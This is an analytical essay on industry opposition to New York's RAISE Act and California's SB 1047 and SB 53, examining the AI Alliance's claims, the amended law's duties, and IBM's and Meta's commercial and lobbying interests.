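The bill did prohibit some releases. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, resulting from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.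 So the bill would have banned large open models as a class only if all of them carried such a risk, and the Association did not argue that they do. The Association also exaggerated when it complained that developers would have to assess "an indefinite range of downstream uses", because few kinds of harm counted.

The letter was least accurate about liability. As introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025, the bill could hold a developer responsible for harm caused by another person if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". That might have covered a great deal of misuse of open models. The Senate's narrower June text required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct to be both reasonably foreseeable and reasonably preventable. The Association evidently knew the newer wording, because it criticised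 the foreseeability and prevention test. Yet it also claimed that developers would be liable for scenarios "they cannot prevent", which the test was meant to exclude.

A stronger version of the complaint is that the preventability test could protect open developers much less than it seems to, because a court might treat keeping the weights private as a reasonable way to prevent misuse. The June bill also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so a cautious company might have withheld a model that was legal to release. That would justify a warning that the bill could deter releases, but "de facto ban" is a much stronger claim.

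RAISE's supporters oversimplified too. Encode, an advocacy group and co-sponsor of SB 1047, replied to industry criticism with a list of claims it called "misleading". It was right that RAISE applied only to developers spending at least $100 million on compute, and that the cybersecurity rules covered only models within the developer's control. But it also said that RAISE "only requires developers to report on how they are testing" for severe risks. The bill that passed in June also prohibited dangerous deployments, and a developer worried about open release had more reason to care about that prohibition than about the reports.

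### What New York enacted

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that she signed the original act, so the milder law described in news reports at the time was a version agreed for later. Axios reported that her redraft copied SB 53 almost word for word and removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of harm. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the release ban will never apply to anyone.

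Hochul partly agreed with the Association. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The Association had also complained of vague standards. But the amended law keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the transparency duties, both of which the Association had criticized in its letter.

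Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out those duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller developers that cross the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each model and reporting serious incidents. The maximum fines are now a tenth of those in the June bill.

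Registration looks a little like a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without it. But Morrison Foerster mentions no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fee. The new office can also add reporting rules.

The Association's warning about obligations on companies that build on frontier models may have become more relevant since its letter. The original bill counted only developers with very large compute budgets. The amended law has no such cost test, and its compute total includes both the original training run and later modifications. On one reading, a startup that fine-tunes a large open-weight model could count as a frontier developer because of computation that another company paid for. Even then, it would have only the lighter duties unless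 its revenue exceeded $500 million.

### SB 53 as a test of the predictions

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's amended law. Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. If a compute threshold and transparency duties were together enough to end open releases, large developers in California should have begun to keep their weights private.

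In August 2026 the press reported that Meta would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, even though the company has its headquarters in California and easily exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold. This counts against the idea that such a law works as a general ban on open releases. It doesn't show that SB 53 has had no effect, because other developers may have delayed or withheld models without announcing it. A company might also keep its weights private to protect its revenue or prevent misuse, so a fall in open releases would not by itself show that the law was responsible.

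SB 53 is a poor test of the Alliance's predictions about SB 1047 because it lacks that bill's release ban and shutdown requirement, the provisions most likely to deter open releases. New York's law won't test those predictions either, because legislators have removed its release ban. The Association's objection to transparency duties is easier to check. The Association predicted that model providers would exclude New York companies, and any provider that does so after 1 January 2027 will probably have to state the exclusion in its public licence terms.

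## Does the campaign serve its members' business interests?

IBM and many other Alliance members would probably make more money if open models spread. Their arguments could still be right, and they could be sincere, since people often believe what benefits them financially. But this incentive is a good reason to check whether they have ever supported a rule that would hurt their own business.

### IBM and the price of models

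A company that adopts AI needs a model, software to connect the model to its data, machines to run it on, and often consultants to set it up. Economists call such products complements because when one gets cheaper, customers tend to buy more of the others. IBM mostly sells complements to the model. Its subsidiary Red Hat makes OpenShift, which companies use to run applications on their own machines or in the cloud. IBM also sells watsonx, a range of tools for building and governing AI systems. Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, put IBM's AI business at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue.

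A closed developer whose customers can't easily leave can raise its prices and sell them its own tools. If customers can swap one model for another, developers have to compete on price, and the software that manages the models becomes more valuable. Krishna made much the same argument in Fortune in November 2026. He warned that a discount on someone else's platform is "a price they set and can revise", and recommended an "AI operating layer" between a company's data and its models. Fortune disclosed above the article that IBM sells this layer.

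Later that month Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80 percent of all tokens within three to five years. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) noted that he was forecasting usage, not revenue, and that the two could differ a lot. Krishna has also said that open-weight models cost 10 to 25 percent as much per token as frontier models, according to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %* on the French site Developpez.com. The table applies both figures to a hypothetical customer that now spends $100 on proprietary models and keeps using the same number of tokens.

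| | Now | 80% open, at 25% of the price | 80% open, at 10% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| Open-weight models | $0 | $20 | $8 |
| Total | $100 | $40 | $28 |
| Saving | | $60 | $72 |

Even if Krishna is right about usage, at least half of this customer's spending on models would still go to proprietary ones. The customer would also have $60 to $72 left over, and IBM would hope to earn some of it. But the customer could instead spend the money on more tokens or buy its tools from one of IBM's competitors.

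There are some signs that IBM already benefits from the spread of AI. *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Red Hat's bookings growth returned to the high teens in the third quarter of 2026. Krishna told analysts that the work of rewriting applications for AI "tends to be a tailwind for Red Hat OpenShift". But neither the growth figure nor the remark separates open models from closed ones, and IBM can make money from both. IBM needs models to be interchangeable, and a licensing regime would threaten that if it left customers with only a few approved suppliers.

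Precision regulation, which IBM recommends, would also suit its business. If banks and employers had to document and audit their high-risk uses of AI, they would need tools to do so, and IBM sells such tools. In the Fortune article, Krishna wrote that the operating layer keeps "the record a regulator will one day ask for".

### Meta's different stake

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it has less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic by giving a model away. Outside developers may improve the model at no cost to Meta, and a good free model makes it harder for Meta's rivals to charge high prices for theirs. These reasons would be weaker if Meta came to depend on selling access to its best models.

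Meta also has a more direct stake in frontier AI laws than IBM. Field's examples of the developers that the RAISE Act was meant to cover included Meta but not IBM. A law with a compute threshold would impose duties on Meta itself but would affect IBM mainly through the models available to its customers.

Meta's political spending is much larger than anything known of the Alliance's. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation between February and June 2024, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. By February 2026, super PACs with Meta's backing were planning to spend $65 million, and one with Anthropic's backing $20 million, as Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported. (A super PAC is a US political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but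 can't give money to candidates.)

Emily Peterson-Cassin, policy director of the campaign group Demand Progress, accused Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of "self-serving, corporate recklessness". She said he let chatbots have romantic conversations with minors while funding super PACs to oppose state laws that could protect them. The charge is serious, but it has little to do with open weights, because a child safety law could apply to Meta's chatbots whether or not Meta published the models behind them.

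Closed developers also lobby on these bills. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. A commitment to open models can't explain Alphabet's interest, so it may not explain Meta's.

### The advertisements against the RAISE Act

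The Alliance's advertisements began on 23 November 2025, less than four weeks before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Field put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and estimated from Meta's Ad Library that they might have reached more than two million people. They were titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" and warned that the bill would slow an industry supporting 400,000 high-tech jobs. Their main subject was jobs, though they also called for AI development to be "open".

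Hochul weakened the bill, but there is no good evidence that the advertisements were the reason. Her redraft followed California's SB 53, which had already become law, and other opponents had spent far more. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York by October. That is at least 12 times Field's estimate for the Alliance. When Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, complained to Transformer of groups that "carpet bomb the legislative process with money", he was talking about venture capital groups in California.

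Field contrasted the Alliance with Leading the Future, a super PAC with "a clear agenda", because the Alliance presents itself as a collaborative effort for safe and open AI and has many universities as members. None of the nine universities and engineering schools that Field asked about the campaign had commented by publication. Two of them, Cornell and New York University, are in New York, the state whose law the advertisements attacked.

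Universities have research reasons to want open models, whatever they think of the RAISE Act. Some members also have ties to closed developers. Field notes that Anthropic has funded programmes at Carnegie Mellon and supplies its Claude models to Northeastern. The universities' membership in the Alliance is therefore poor evidence that academics opposed the bill, but a voter who saw the Alliance's name might easily have assumed they did.

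### Accusations of regulatory capture

Like Krishna, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz and another opponent of AI rules, has warned of regulatory capture. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reports that he called parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". But companies can also capture regulation by stopping or weakening it, and critics suspect the opponents of these bills of doing so.

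IBM and Andreessen Horowitz have both been clients of the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). The article also reported that he attended a White House meeting on AI on 10 December 2025, the day before President Trump signed an order to thwart state AI laws. Lobbyists commonly serve several companies with similar aims, so sharing one doesn't show that the two firms planned a campaign together.

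Companies tend to take the side that suits their products. The National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the companies' letter. But some supporters of open weights are customers as well as sellers. Cybersecurity Dive read the industry's July 2026 campaign as a sign that companies feared relying on closed systems for work such as drug discovery. A customer that doesn't want to depend on one supplier is still self-interested, but its interest is closer to the public's than that of a company trying to escape safety duties.

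Both accusations of capture could be correct. A licensing requirement could protect OpenAI from new competitors, and having no rules could save Meta the cost of safety work. Legislators would still have to judge whether a particular rule would prevent enough harm to justify the burden it imposes.

### What IBM supported before the Alliance

IBM was arguing for precision regulation almost four years before the Alliance launched and nearly three before ChatGPT appeared. In *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, written for IBM's policy lab and dated 21 January 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) proposed that every company that provides or owns an AI system should assess its potential for harm, keep detailed, auditable records for high-risk uses, and test for bias before and after deployment.

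IBM proposed precision regulation in 2020, before Altman proposed licensing, so it was not responding to him. But IBM was already selling technology to businesses by then, so the early date doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Parts of the plan were also quite gentle on companies. In the paper, dated April 2023 in one later copy, IBM (2023) said governments could encourage testing without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". It also suggested some protection from liability for companies that certify their compliance with recognised standards.

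Krishna's support for liability is better evidence of conviction, because it could cost IBM money. In a 2023 interview with Politico, he admitted this position probably didn't make him "very popular". He accepted that IBM would face some legal risk. But he expected the risk to be limited, because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. A much wider range of people could use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2.

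Liability would therefore have cost IBM less than it would have cost its competitors, probably including Meta, with which IBM launched the Alliance later that year. That makes Krishna's position less of a sacrifice, but it also shows that IBM was willing to support a principle that could hurt its main partner.

### Support from outside the Alliance

Organisations with no cloud software or consulting business to protect shared some of the Alliance's worries about SB 1047. On 8 August 2024 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, wrote to Senator Wiener together with Hugging Face, an Alliance member (Mozilla, 2024). They argued that developers could not responsibly certify what strangers would do with an open model, just as the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

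The three organisations asked for more specific changes than the Alliance did. They wanted legislators to define "reasonable assurance", a term the final bill replaced with "reasonable care". They also wanted the criteria for covered models to be updated regularly, so they were willing to accept a threshold. They praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation".

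Mozilla continued to warn of harm to open source after the legislature passed the amended bill, so its objections were not just a negotiating position. Mozilla and EleutherAI are not neutral, since both have long been committed to openness, but their letter shows that someone could object to SB 1047 without IBM's or Meta's commercial motives.

The Alliance has also cited the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law and doesn't sell AI models. In a 2024 statement, the commission concluded that open-weight models could "drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice". This supports the Alliance's economic argument but doesn't show whether any particular safety duty is too burdensome.

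### Has the Alliance supported any binding duty?

IBM and Meta would oppose licences whether they acted from conviction or business interest, so their opposition doesn't show which motivates them. A better test is whether they would support a rule that lets developers publish their weights but requires them to do some safety work. IBM has supported something like this. In 2023, Montgomery asked the Senate to make developers disclose technical information about their models. The Alliance does not seem to have endorsed any binding duty on frontier developers. When it called for a veto of SB 1047, it said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but gave no example.

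The AI Alliance had a good opportunity to propose a duty for frontier developers in spring 2025, when the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened asked for comments on its draft report. The Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the group to explain why more AI regulation was needed and suggested that existing laws could often be enough. It also warned against making developers "micromanage" how others use their models. The Alliance wanted policies that encourage open research, but it proposed no duty for frontier developers.

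When the group also asked where scientists were having trouble reaching consensus, the Alliance listed five open models for specialised work. Three were IBM projects, including one with NASA, and a fourth came from Aitomatic, whose Christopher Nguyen was on the trade association's first board. The models may well be useful, but the answer reads more like an advertisement for members' work than a response to the question.

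Besides seeking freedom from regulation, the AI Alliance recommended in its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that the government prioritise open source models for its own use. Such a preference could save public money and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. It would also help members that sell or support open models. Krishna, speaking for IBM, told IANS in November 2026 that he opposed top-down industrial policy because its supporters were asking the government "to pick winners". The Alliance's proposal favours a type of model rather than a particular company, but it would still shift demand towards what IBM sells.

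The AI Alliance's response to the RAISE Act is the strongest evidence that the campaign aims to do more than stop licences. The bill required no licence, and its ban on dangerous releases gave supporters of open models a genuine reason to oppose it. But the Alliance also complained of "vague and overly broad risk and transparency requirements". Having to publish a safety plan doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights, and it fits the Alliance's own argument that outsiders should be able to examine AI systems. The Alliance could reasonably have asked for clearer wording, but its association dismissed the safety protocol instead.

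Other developers have accepted such duties. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, which it acknowledged would govern developers like itself. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, because it keeps its weights private and a large company can afford the paperwork. Its endorsement shows that a frontier developer can support a binding transparency law and stay in business, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was acting on principle. The Alliance could have supported the transparency duties in the RAISE Act and opposed only the release ban. A belief in open models would explain that position much better than it explains opposing both.
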